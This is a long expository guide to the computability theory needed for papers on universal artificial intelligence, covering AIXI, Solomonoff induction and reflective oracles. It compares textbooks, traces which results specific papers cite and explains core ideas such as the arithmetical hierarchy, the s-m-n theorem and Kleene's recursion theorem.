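# Textbooks and self-study routes into computability theory for universal artificial intelligence

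## What the papers are about and what each book is for

Computability theory is the part of mathematical logic that studies which questions a program can answer, given unlimited time and memory, and how the questions no program can answer compare in difficulty. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene and Alan Turing founded it in the 1930s. Marcus Hutter introduced universal artificial intelligence in 2000 as a theory of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment, whatever program generates that environment. The theory ignores limits on computing time and memory, and no program can implement its central agent, AIXI, exactly. Describing how far AIXI is from being computable requires the vocabulary of computability theory, which few machine learning researchers have studied. Several textbooks teach it, and comparing them requires some understanding of its concepts.

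### Programs, lists and oracles

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. A finite program controls a head that moves along an endless tape one cell at a time, reads the symbol there and may write another. Turing introduced the machine in 1936 and argued, by analysing how a person calculates on paper, that such machines can carry out any mechanical procedure. In his draft textbook *Computability Theory and Applications* (2011), the logician Robert Soare urges every student to read that short argument in the original, because textbooks, including his own, rarely give it. For most purposes, any ordinary programming language with unlimited memory can replace the Turing machine. Since a program is a finite text, we can number all programs, and a single universal program can run any other from its number.

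A set of whole numbers is computable if some program halts on every whole number and correctly determines whether it is in the set. The primes are an example. A set is computably enumerable, or c.e., if a program can list its members, even if no program can recognise the non-members.

The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, shows that a c.e. set need not be computable. The set of programs that stop is c.e. because a program can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, printing a program's number as soon as it halts. The set is not computable, because from any supposed decision procedure one can build a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Nor can a program list the programs that run forever.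 If it could, one could decide halting by running both lists side by side until the given program appeared on one of them.

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query a fixed outside source, typically about whether a number is in some set A. Turing described it in about a page in 1939. In 1944 Emil Post used it to compare sets: B is computable from A if a machine with A as its oracle can decide B. Sets computable from each other have the same Turing degree. Soare regards this as the most important concept in the subject, since researchers rarely prove results about computable sets and mostly compare noncomputable ones. A machine with the halting set as its oracle can decide halting for ordinary programs. By the argument just given, it cannot decide halting for machines with that same oracle, so their halting problem is harder still.

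### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts sets by the alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers needed to define them. Each definition starts from a computable relation R, which a program can check for any particular numbers.

- **Σ1:** x is in the set if there exists an s with R(x, s). The programs that halt form a Σ1 set, since program x halts if there is a number of steps s after which it has stopped. The Σ1 sets are exactly the c.e. sets.
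- **Π1:** x is in the set if R(x, s) holds for all s. The programs that never halt form a Π1 set.
- **Σ2:** x is in the set if there exists a b such that R(x, b, s) holds for all s. The programs that halt on only finitely many inputs form a Σ2 set: there is a bound b such that, for every s, program x fails to halt within s steps on each input from b to b + s.

In general, Σn and Πn definitions use n alternating quantifiers, starting with "there exists" for Σn and "for all" for Πn. A set is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. The Δ1 sets are the computable ones. The Δ2 sets are those that a machine can decide with the halting set as its oracle. These are also the limit computable sets, for which a program produces a sequence of guesses that settles on the right answer, with no sign of when it has settled.

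Universal agents work with probabilities and expected rewards, so similar distinctions are needed for functions whose values are real numbers. Such a function is estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, even if no error bound is known. An example of a lower semicomputable value is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. A program can simulate more and more coin sequences for longer and longer and add up the probabilities of those that halt, but no program can tell in general how far the total is from the true value. As with sets, a function is limit computable if a program's guesses converge to the right value. A function f is lower semicomputable exactly when the set of pairs (x, q), with q a fraction below f(x), is c.e., which links these definitions to the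 hierarchy.

### Semimeasures, the universal mixture, AIXI and reflective oracles

A program that prints bits one at a time, and may toss coins as it runs, defines a function ν, where ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. An ordinary probability measure would satisfy ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), since another bit must follow x. But a program may print x and then compute forever without printing anything more, so ν only has to satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1). A function that meets this condition and is at most one on the empty string is called a semimeasure. For example, if a program tosses one coin, prints zeros forever on heads and prints nothing on tails, then ν is one on the empty string, one half on "0" and zero on "1". The values for "0" and "1" sum to only one half because the program prints nothing with probability one half.

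The universal mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), where every weight is positive and the weights sum to at most one. Semimeasures with shorter descriptions usually get larger weights. The mixture uses semimeasures because a program can list all the lower semicomputable ones, while no program can list exactly the computable measures. Since ξ(x) is never smaller than wᵢ νᵢ(x), no semimeasure on the list can exceed the mixture by more than a constant factor. Ray Solomonoff used this to show that if the data come from a computable distribution, prediction with a universal prior becomes as good as prediction with the true distribution.

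AIXI extends the idea from predicting to acting. The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent chooses an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, up to a last cycle m. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the choice in one line, which in slightly shortened form reads:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

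Here ξ is the universal mixture over environments. It sums 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that outputs exactly those observations and rewards when given the actions a₁…aₘ, where ℓ(q) is the length of q. Shorter programs get more weight, and a program drops out of the sum once its output disagrees with the history. The alternating "max" and "Σ" are ordinary planning, which picks the best action at each of the agent's moves and averages over the environment's responses. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

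Questions of computability arise at several points in that line. Finding the programs that contribute to ξ means waiting for programs that may never produce the next observation, so ξ can only be approached from below. In plain prediction, the probability of the next bit is a quotient of two such numbers, and its approximations can move in either direction because the denominator may still rise. The "arg max" then compares expected rewards that the agent knows only as limits. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit computable for a fixed finite lifetime, which is right wherever one action is strictly best. Where two actions tie exactly, the estimates may switch between them forever. This is why researchers are interested in ε-optimal policies, rules for acting whose value is always within ε of the best possible. An endless lifetime adds one more limit. In *On the computability of Solomonoff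 induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) use the arithmetical hierarchy to prove upper bounds and, in most cases, matching lower bounds on how incomputable each object is.

Having several agents raises a different difficulty. AIXI assumes that a computable distribution generates its environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

A reflective oracle is meant to close that gap. It takes a machine M, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and a fraction p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if that probability is above p, and no if the probability of output 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random, which keeps it consistent. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer.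 If the oracle always answered yes, M would output 0, and if it always answered no, M would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither rule applies. Agents that share such an oracle can include one another among the environments they consider.

### The books

Rogers's *Theory of recursive functions and effective computability* (1967) covers general computability theory as a whole. Soare's *Recursively enumerable sets and degrees* (1987) concentrates on computably enumerable (c.e.) sets and their Turing degrees. Much of the work on these sets and degrees grew out of the priority method, which Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik used independently in 1956–57 to build a c.e. set that is neither computable nor as hard as the halting set. Soare's shorter *Turing Computability* (2016) has a part on Π01 classes,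 which are the sets of infinite paths through computable trees. A basis theorem guarantees that every non-empty Π01 class has a member of limited complexity.

*An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 2019) starts from the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It also covers algorithmic probability, the theory that includes the universal mixture. *Computability and Randomness* (Nies, 2009) and *Algorithmic Randomness and Complexity* (Downey and Hirschfeldt, 2010) are mainly about randomness. Their standard notion is Martin-Löf randomness, which an infinite sequence has if it passes every effective statistical test. Hutter's 2005 book and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) cover the agents themselves.

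The table draws on publishers' descriptions, authors' pages and library catalogues. A dash stands where these contain nothing on the point.

| Book | Edition | Pages | Intended readers or prerequisites | Purpose | Exercises and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | 1967; paperback 1987 | xix + 482 | — | — (part of the material dates from a 1957 volume) | Exercises |
| Soare 1987 | First | xviii + 437 | Students and researchers | A study of computable functions and "computably generated sets" (subtitle) | Exercises |
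| Soare 2016 | First | xxxvi + 263 | Advanced undergraduates, graduates, researchers | To teach computability as an art that one practises | Exercises in most chapters |
| Li and Vitányi | Fourth, 2019 | xxiii + 834 | Advanced undergraduates, graduates, researchers; "self-contained" | Kolmogorov complexity and its applications | Exercises of varying difficulty, with solutions |
| Nies | 2009 | xv + 433 | — | The interplay of complexity and randomness in sets of natural numbers | Exercises, with solutions at the back |
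| Downey and Hirschfeldt | 2010 | xxviii + 855 | Graduates and researchers | A comprehensive treatment of algorithmic randomness | — |
| Hutter | 2005 | xx + 278 | — | To interest AI researchers in algorithmic information theory, and theorists in AI | Problems in most chapters, some of them open; solutions mostly handwritten |
| Hutter and colleagues | 2024 | 516 | Late undergraduates; a long chapter supplies the background | A gentle introduction, plus the progress of twenty years | — |

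Rogers's 1987 paperback has the same 482 numbered pages as the first printing, so a page reference to one probably fits the other. Hutter's 2005 book appeared in October 2004, and some authors cite it under the earlier year. The 2024 book is a separate work rather than a second edition. Hutter and colleagues call it both a prequel and a sequel, easier on the prerequisites and harder in some of its later topics.

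A newcomer should treat "self-contained" with some caution. Hutter, on *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, calls Li and Vitányi's book an excellent introduction but says it requires a background in theoretical computer science, particularly computability theory. Both descriptions are defensible, because the opening chapter reviews the basics of computability but moves quickly for a reader new to the halting problem.

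The randomness and complexity texts by Nies and by Li and Vitányi are better than the books on agents for solutions, which matter to someone working alone. Some of Hutter's problems are research questions that even experts may not have solved, and he offers prizes of 50 to 500 euros for them. One prize of 100 euros is for a universal semimeasure whose predictions converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and the largest is for better performance bounds for AIXI.

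### "Recursive" and "computable"

Rogers's book and Soare's earlier one use "recursive" where newer books use "computable", but the theorems are the same. Church and Kleene chose "recursive" in 1935, taking it from Gödel's definition of functions by systems of equations. Turing published his machines a year later, when "computer" still meant a person with pencil and paper. Kleene's papers and his 1952 textbook then kept "recursive" standard for decades.

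In *Computability and Recursion* (1996), Soare argued for replacing "recursive" with "computable", because "recursive" had come to mean at least four things, including "defined by induction", which is how most outsiders understood it. He compared seven standard textbooks and found that Rogers's and his own from 1987 both define the computable functions by Turing machines and then call them "recursive". A reader of those two books can therefore read "recursive" as "computable" throughout.

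Some logicians objected to the new terms. Martin Davis, who had written a textbook on the subject in 1958, explained in *what is computability theory?*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that he disliked "c.e." and preferred "semi-computable". Another contributor, in *Recursive vs Computable*, accepted "computability theory" but called "computably enumerable" absurd because nobody had used it before. Most specialists had still adopted the new terms by 1999, according to Soare. The change was slower in computer science as a whole. *Is it Recursive, Computable or Decidable?* (2004), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes the old and new terms in use together, along with a third pair, "decidable" and "recognizable", from Michael Sipser's popular textbook.

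| Older or alternative term | Term used from here on |
|---|---|
| recursive set or function; decidable set | computable |
| recursively enumerable (r.e.); recognizable; semi-computable set | computably enumerable (c.e.) |
| recursive in A | computable from A |
| degree of unsolvability | Turing degree |
| recursion theory; recursive function theory | computability theory |
| recursive or computable, of a real-valued function | estimable |
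| enumerable, of a semimeasure or other real-valued function | lower semicomputable |
| approximable, of a real-valued function | limit computable |

The last three rows matter most for the literature on agents. Hutter's 2005 book uses the term "enumerable semimeasures", which someone who has just read Soare could easily mistake for a statement about c.e. sets. "Recursive" is also still used in its proper sense of something defined in terms of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own number, has the same name in old and new books.

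## Finding out which results the papers use

The eight books compared in the previous section total about 4,100 numbered pages, and the papers on universal agents use only a small part of them. A reader can find that part by noting each textbook result that the papers' definitions and proofs rely on. This section uses five papers as evidence, two on how far AIXI and Solomonoff induction are from being computable and three on reflective oracles.

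### Citations in the papers on AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of the agent in the arithmetical hierarchy. Its companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), does the same for the universal prior and for agents that seek information instead of reward. Leike and Hutter's 2017 article covers both subjects.

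Both 2015 papers take the same three items from Nies. Definition 1.2.1 is many-one reducibility, which uses a program to turn questions about one set into questions about another. Definition 1.4.10 defines the Σn sets. Theorem 1.4.13 is Post's theorem, that a set is Σn exactly when a machine with a suitable oracle can list its members. All three are in Nies's first chapter, before the book covers randomness, and Rogers and Soare teach the same material.

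Leike and Hutter cite only section 4.5 of Li and Vitányi by number. It covers the monotone machine, which never takes back what it has printed, and the results that Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable (Theorem 4.5.2), that the prior is neither computable nor a measure (Lemma 4.5.3), and that every lower semicomputable measure is computable (Lemma 4.5.1). These numbers are from the third edition (2008), so a reader with the fourth should look for the statements themselves. A subsection and a theorem can also share a number, as with 4.5.2.

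The AIXI paper leans most on Hutter's 2005 book. It draws on six numbered items from chapter 5:

- the definitions of an optimal policy (5.19) and of the value of a policy over an endless lifetime (5.30);
- two theorems cited for the linearity of that value in the environment (5.21 and 5.31);
- the theorem that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy (5.36);
- the section showing that the universal mixture is lower semicomputable (5.10).

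Leike and Hutter also use equation 4.12, from chapter 4, to replace the book's definition of value with one that includes rewards received before an environment stops responding. This change lets them prove that an ε-optimal agent with an endless lifetime is limit computable.

Some steps rely on research papers that textbooks don't replace. Leike and Hutter's proof that the conditional form of Solomonoff's prior is not lower semicomputable starts from a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. The AIXI paper gets the existence of an optimal policy from a 2014 article by Lattimore and Hutter on discounting. A first-time reader can take both results on trust and still follow the arguments built on them.

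### Citations in the papers on reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced these oracles to treat the players of a game as ordinary parts of the world. The paper cites only one theorem of computability theory by name in its main argument, Kleene's second recursion theorem, and gives no page or theorem number for it. It uses the theorem first to write two programs that each have access to the other's source code, and later to define agents whose descriptions refer to one another. Beyond that, the argument needs probability and the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

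*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) addresses a problem from game theory. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if its prior gives positive probability to the strategies they actually play. Game theorists say such a prior contains a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. The paper uses a reflective oracle to construct one. The same result is Corollary 7.21 in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

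Leike and colleagues cite Theorem 27 of Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) for a machine that knows its own code. They cite section 4.2 of Li and Vitányi for treating a semimeasure as a probability measure on finite and infinite strings together, and subsection 4.5.2 for monotone machines. Unlike Li and Vitányi, they use machines that print one symbol at a time when given the string so far, so the conditional probabilities have to be lower semicomputable. To show that this condition is stricter than the usual one, they cite Theorem 6 of a Leike and Hutter paper on AIXI. The papers on AIXI therefore come first in the reading order, at least as far as that theorem.

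A longer version of this work, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), has different references. It lists Kleene's book, Li and Vitányi, and both of Hutter's books, but not Rogers, Soare, Nies, or Downey and Hirschfeldt. It also lists Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis* and a 1952 article by Ky Fan, which extends Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. The paper uses Fan's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist when machines can print more than two symbols, and Rudin's book for one fact about the space in which the proof takes place.

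### The tools and the books that teach them

The second column names papers that clearly use the tool, though others may use it too. "None" in the third column means those papers use the result without citing a source.

| Tool | Papers that use it | What the authors cite | Books that teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal arguments and the halting problem | All five | None | Rogers, Soare |
| Recursion theorem | Fallenstein and colleagues; Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues | Kleene (1952), Theorem 27, or no number | Rogers, Soare |
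| Many-one reducibility | Leike and Hutter, both 2015 papers | Nies 1.2.1 | Nies, Rogers, Soare |
| Arithmetical hierarchy and Post's theorem | Leike and Hutter, both 2015 papers | Nies 1.4.10 and 1.4.13 | Nies, Rogers, Soare |
| Limit lemma (limit computable means Δ2) | Leike and Hutter, both 2015 papers; Leike and colleagues | None | Nies, Soare |
| Monotone machines and semimeasures | Leike and Hutter, both 2015 papers; Leike and colleagues | Li and Vitányi 4.2 and 4.5.2 | Li and Vitányi |
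| Lower semicomputable measures are estimable | Leike and Hutter on AIXI; Wyeth and colleagues | Li and Vitányi, Lemma 4.5.1, or none | Li and Vitányi |
| Turning a semimeasure into a measure | Leike and Hutter on Solomonoff induction; Wyeth and colleagues, for comparison | Li and Vitányi 4.5.3; Hutter and colleagues 2.8.2 | Li and Vitányi; Hutter and colleagues |
| Sampling by cutting up an interval, as in the coding theorem | Wyeth and colleagues | Li and Vitányi, no number | Li and Vitányi |
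| Value functions and optimal policies | Leike and Hutter on AIXI; Wyeth and colleagues | Hutter (2005), 4.12, 5.19 and 5.30 | Both of Hutter's books |
| Universal mixture over environments | Leike and Hutter, both 2015 papers | Hutter (2005), 5.1.2, 5.10 and 5.36 | Both of Hutter's books |
| Searching a tree of finite approximations | Leike and colleagues; Wyeth and colleagues | None | Soare (2016), under Π01 classes |
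| Fixed-point theorem in infinite dimensions | Wyeth and colleagues | Ky Fan (1952), Rudin | None of the eight |

The two 2015 papers on AIXI and the paper by Wyeth and colleagues do not use Martin-Löf randomness, the structure of the Turing degrees or the priority method. These are the main subjects of Downey and Hirschfeldt's book, most of Nies's book, and Soare's 1987 book.

### What a count of citations misses

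Authors tend to cite results they expect readers to look up and omit those they consider common knowledge, but the omitted results can matter more to a newcomer. For example, Leike and Hutter cite Post's theorem in both 2015 papers, but it does not appear in any proof they write out. The theorem is useful background because it explains why each level of the hierarchy corresponds to a stronger oracle.

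Leike and Hutter introduce the rules for manipulating quantifiers with "It can be shown" and cite nothing, yet they use them to find the complexity of an optimal agent's expected reward. The condition that this reward exceeds a given fraction begins "for all, for all, there exists, there exists". Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type merge because one number can encode a pair, so the condition reduces to "for all, there exists", which puts it in Π2. A reader who has never done this would get stuck at that line, even after looking up every numbered reference. Both papers also state without proof a lemma listing which operations on real-valued functions preserve their level in the hierarchy, and they apply it repeatedly.

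The limit lemma is just as easy to overlook. In their proof that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, Leike and colleagues use a halting oracle to compute the answers of a limit computable oracle. They don't justify this step, since anyone who has taken a course in computability theory knows it is possible.

A paper may cite a result in one place and use it without citation in others. Wyeth and colleagues use the recursion theorem three times but cite Kleene for only one of these uses, when a machine queries the oracle about itself. They give no citation when they prove that a Nash equilibrium exists or when they build a strategy that mixes all the others, although they call the theorem the core of that last construction. Counting references would rank the recursion theorem equal to a fact about metric spaces cited from Rudin, but a reader needs the theorem throughout the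 paper and Rudin's fact in only one paragraph of an appendix.

A proof may also repeat the argument of a textbook theorem without naming the theorem. To obtain a limit computable reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues search a tree of finite approximations, backtracking when an approximation cannot be extended. The tree defines a Π⁰₁ class, and by one of the basis theorems, every nonempty Π⁰₁ class has a limit computable member. The paper spells out the search, so a reader can follow it without having heard of Π⁰₁ classes. A reader who knows the basis theorem will recognise the argument and see that it works only if the tree has an infinite path. Leike and colleagues get that path from the earlier theorem that reflective oracles exist. They call their proof constructive, but it depends on that existence theorem, whose proof they describe as non-constructive.

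Theorem and section numbers in citations can also be wrong. In the AIXI paper, Leike and Hutter cite Theorem 5.31 of Hutter's book for the claim that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. In the proof that follows, they cite Theorem 5.36 for that claim and Theorem 5.31 for the linearity of value, so the first citation is probably a mistake. Wyeth and colleagues cite section 7.3 of the 2016 conference paper for their definition of a multi-player game, but that number fits Leike's thesis better, where the section after 7.2.3 covers environments with several agents.

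A small error in one paper shows why readers need training as well as a list of tools. Leike and Hutter state Post's theorem correctly in the AIXI paper, with an oracle for a Σn−1-*complete* set, which is a set in Σn−1 to which every other set in the class reduces. In the companion paper, they write "hard" instead of "complete", which drops the requirement that the set belong to Σn−1. The theorem then fails, because a hard set can be too powerful. For n = 2, for example, the oracle could be the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle. That set is Σ1-hard, and a machine that can query it can list sets outside Σ2. No proof in the companion paper depends on the wording. A reader who has worked through a few reductions would notice the error, but one who had only looked up definitions might copy it.

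### Auditing a new paper in half an hour

The same procedure works on a new paper. The examples below come from a paper by Wyeth and colleagues that is long enough to be a fair test.

1. **Mark the books in the reference list (five minutes).** The list has 25 entries, of which six are books: Kleene, Rudin, Li and Vitányi, Hutter's two, and von Neumann and Morgenstern on game theory. Note the edition of each.
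2. **Search the text for each book (eight minutes).** Write down the theorem or section number, and whether the authors use it for a definition, for a step in a proof or as background. Kleene and Rudin appear once each in the text and Li and Vitányi twice, without a section number either time.
3. **Search for uncited tools (seven minutes).** Useful search terms are "well-known", "implicitly", "it can be shown", "diagonal", "enumerate", "recursion theorem" and "compact". "Implicitly" leads to the recursion theorem in the proof about Nash equilibria, and "compact" leads to Tychonoff's theorem, a result from topology that the authors use without a reference. Search for the older terms listed in the previous section as well.
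4. **Trace the main theorem backwards (seven minutes).** Start from the result in the abstract and list what its proof calls on, then what those results call on. Here the main theorem states that limit computable strategies converge towards equilibrium in any computable game. It needs a limit computable reflective oracle, which needs the tree search, which needs the existence of reflective oracles, which needs Ky Fan's theorem. It also needs an earlier result about Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.
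5. **Sort the list (three minutes).** Put each tool under "learn", "look up" or "take on trust". A tool that turns up in several proofs belongs under "learn", however rarely the authors cite it. Ky Fan's theorem can go under "take on trust", because the authors quote it in full and the rest of the paper uses only its conclusion. A tool that appears only in the introduction can wait.

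## Choosing a first book on machines, enumerable sets and self-reference

Most of the tools that a newcomer needs to learn, rather than look up, for the agent papers rest on six ideas: a numbering of all programs, the universal program, dovetailing, the s-m-n theorem, many-one reduction and Kleene's recursion theorem. A reader who can prove the statements below unaided is ready for the arithmetical hierarchy. Some popular introductory books omit the s-m-n theorem or the recursion theorem, and others cover all six ideas at a pace that suits readers who have seen them before.

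### Numbering, universal programs and dovetailing

Here run(e, x) means the result of running program number e on input x, which textbooks usually write as φₑ(x). The result is undefined if the program never stops, so each program computes a partial function, one that may lack a value for some inputs. A function with a value for every input is total. A universal program takes e and x and returns run(e, x), or runs forever if program e never stops on x.

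The numbering includes programs that fail to halt because no program can list only programs that halt on every input and still include one for each total computable function. Suppose a program could produce such a list, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Then d(n) = run(pₙ, n) + 1 would be total and computable. But for every n, d would differ from pₙ's function at input n, so the list would miss d. The universal mixture uses semimeasures for the same reason.

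Dovetailing lists the halting programs by running more of them for longer at each stage. It can also list the programs that halt on at least one input. Stage s runs each program from 0 to s on each input from 0 to s for s steps, and prints the number of any program that halts. If program e halts on input x after t steps, the search prints e by stage max(e, x, t). The list may contain the same number more than once, which does no harm.

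### The s-m-n theorem and a reduction in full

The s-m-n theorem concerns programs with several inputs. In its simplest form, there is a total computable function s such that, for all e, x and y,

run(s(e, x), y) = run(e, x, y).

Program s(e, x) is program e with its first input fixed as x. Programmers call this partial application. The lecture slides *The Recursion Theorem* (2008) describe how to do this with Turing machines. The new machine writes the fixed inputs on the tape in front of its starting position and then behaves like the original machine. In the name "s-m-n theorem", m is the number of fixed inputs and n is the number of free ones. The function s only edits a program's text and never runs it, so s halts even when program e does not.

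A set A is many-one reducible to a set B if there is a total computable function f such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. If a program can decide B, another can decide A by computing f(x) and checking whether it is in B. If a program can list B, another can list A by dovetailing over all x and printing each x when f(x) appears in the list of B. Proofs mostly use the contrapositives of these facts, that if no program can decide A then none can decide B, and likewise for listing.

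As an example, let K be the set of programs that halt when given their own number as input, and let Tot be the set of programs that halt on every input. K is c.e. but not computable. We can show that Tot is not computable by reducing K to it:

1. Let f(e) be the program "ignore the input y, run program e on input e, and stop if it stops".
2. The function f is total and computable. Some program m, using the universal program, returns run(e, e) when given e and y, so we can take f(e) = s(m, e).
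3. If e is in K, then f(e) halts on every input, so f(e) is in Tot.
4. If e is not in K, then f(e) halts on no input, so f(e) is not in Tot.

A program that decided Tot would therefore decide K, which is impossible.

A small change to the reduction shows that Tot is not even c.e. Let g(e) be the program that, on input y, runs program e on input e for y steps, then runs forever if e has stopped and halts otherwise. If e is not in K, g(e) halts on every y. If program e stops on input e after t steps, g(e) runs forever on every y from t upwards. So e is outside K exactly when g(e) is in Tot. If a program could list Tot, another could list the programs outside K, and running that list alongside a list of K would decide K, which is impossible. The reduction f shows that the complement of Tot is not c.e. either, so a full description of Tot's difficulty needs the second level of the hierarchy.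 Leike and Hutter use reductions of the same kind to prove lower bounds for agents, with an environment in place of the program g(e).

### A program that knows its own code

The usual proof that halting is undecidable needs a program that can get hold of its own code, and the recursion theorem justifies that step. Let b(e, y) be any partial computable function, which we can read as "what the program should do on input y if its own number is e". The theorem asserts that some program e really behaves this way:

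run(e, y) = b(e, y) for every y.

The proof needs only the s-m-n theorem. Let m be a program that, on inputs x and y, first computes s(x, x) and then returns b(s(x, x), y). Now let e = s(m, m), which is program m with its own number fixed as the first input. Then

run(e, y) = run(s(m, m), y) = run(m, m, y) = b(s(m, m), y) = b(e, y).

The first equality holds by the definition of e, the second by the s-m-n theorem, the third by the definition of m, and the last by the definition of e.

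Program e begins by computing s(m, m), which is its own number. It does not contain a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to be shorter than the text containing it. The MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) slides introduce this difficulty by analogy: a factory that makes cars must be more complex than a car, so a factory that makes factories seems impossible. The proof avoids the difficulty by using a template and a rule for filling it in. A two-line Python program in the University of Waterloo's course notes, *Recursion Theorem*, works the same way. Its first line stores a template with a gap, and its second prints the template with the template itself in the gap, which reproduces both lines.

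Setting b(e, y) = e gives a program that prints its own number whatever the input. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto use a machine's access to its own code to carry out ordinary recursion. Their example computes factorials. It returns 1 on input 0, and on any other input x it fetches its own code, runs it on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x.

Suppose that a program D decides halting. Let b(e, y) run forever if D reports that program e halts on y, and stop otherwise. The theorem provides a program that does the opposite of what D reports about it, so D cannot exist. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) describes this as a proof by self-reference rather than diagonalization. This is fair, although the proof of the theorem still uses the diagonal argument, at the step where m receives its own number. The machine that queries a reflective oracle about its own output gets its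 number in the same way, from a version of the theorem for oracle machines.

Many books state the theorem in another form, introduced by Rogers: for every total computable f, some program e computes the same function as f(e). This follows from the form above by setting b(e, y) = run(f(e), y). Cutland's textbook calls it the second recursion theorem, because Kleene proved two, and Soare's *Turing Computability* (2016) calls it the recursion theorem or fixed point theorem.

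### Common mistakes, and questions that expose them

Two questions can show whether a reader is confusing a program with the function it computes. The first is whether there is a number e such that programs e and e + 1 compute the same function. There is, by the fixed-point form of the recursion theorem with f(e) = e + 1, but someone who treats programs and functions as the same thing will say no, because e and e + 1 are never equal. The second is whether a function is computable if it returns 1 on every input when Goldbach's conjecture is true and 0 on every input when it is false. It is, because one of two very short programs computes it, even though nobody knows which one. Epstein and Carnielli's textbook *Computability* has a section called "Algorithm vs. Algorithmic Function" just before the chapter on Turing machines, according to its contents list (Advanced Reasoning Forum, 2023).

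Readers can confuse "enumerable" with "decidable". If a program has been listing the members of a set for a year and 5 has not appeared, we still can't conclude that 5 is not in the set, because it may appear tomorrow. Hunacek's (2012) review of Rebecca Weber's textbook *Computability Theory* quotes her short account of the difference: "Intuitively speaking, it's the waiting." But if the program lists an infinite set in increasing order, we can decide whether 5 is in it by waiting until either 5 or a larger number appears, so every such set is decidable.

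A reduction shows only that the target problem is at least as hard as the source, so to show that a new problem is hard, one must reduce a known hard problem to it. A reduction in the other direction doesn't show this. For example, the set of primes is many-one reducible to the halting problem, but it is decidable.

A reader may confuse editing a program with running it. The function f in the reduction above halts on e even if program e never stops, because f returns the text of a program and never runs it. A reader who is unsure about this should go back to the s-m-n theorem.

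**Confusing "recursive" with "primitive recursive".** Ackermann's function is computable, since a program can follow its definition. But it grows faster than any primitive recursive function, meaning any function that a program can compute when every loop has a limit fixed before it begins. Hunacek's review calls the function "not recursive", when the correct statement is that it is not primitive recursive. In the older books "recursive" means computable, so the review's wording wrongly implies that the function is not computable.

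### How the books compare

Smith's *Beginning Mathematical Logic* (2022) is the most useful published comparison, because he ranks books for people studying alone and says he might rank them differently for a lecture course. He strongly recommends reading several books that overlap in level, to see the same material from different angles. His guide is for students of mathematics and philosophy, and he says he hardly had computer scientists in mind. His main recommendations therefore lead towards Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the papers on agents do not use.

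On *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, Hutter recommends *Introduction to Automata Theory, Languages, and Computation* by Hopcroft, Motwani and Ullman as background. He places it in the third year of university, after a course on algorithms, and warns that the third edition is heavily simplified compared with the originals. It omits the s-m-n and recursion theorems, which are in Hopcroft and Ullman's 1979 edition. Its first seven chapters are mostly about finite automata and grammars, a detour for this purpose. Only chapters 8 and 9 are worth reading here, for their patient introduction to Turing machines, undecidability and reductions.

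Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* has a similar readership and a better selection of material. Smith praises it for taking time over key concepts and the ideas behind proofs. Chapters 3 to 5 cover machines, decidability and reductions, and section 6.1 proves the recursion theorem. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) covers part of that section in a different way, which suits Smith's advice about overlap. MIT OpenCourseWare also publishes a transcript of a lecture on the recursion theorem. Sipser uses the idea of the s-m-n theorem without naming it, so readers still have to learn the notation elsewhere.

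Cutland's *Computability* (1980) starts from a register machine, an idealised computer whose numbered stores each hold a whole number, and covers all six ideas. Smith calls the book "beautifully lucid" and warmly recommends it as a second step for anyone who has managed most of Boolos and Jeffrey's *Computability and Logic*. Hunacek points out that it omits the arithmetical hierarchy, so a reader of the agent papers will need another book soon afterwards.

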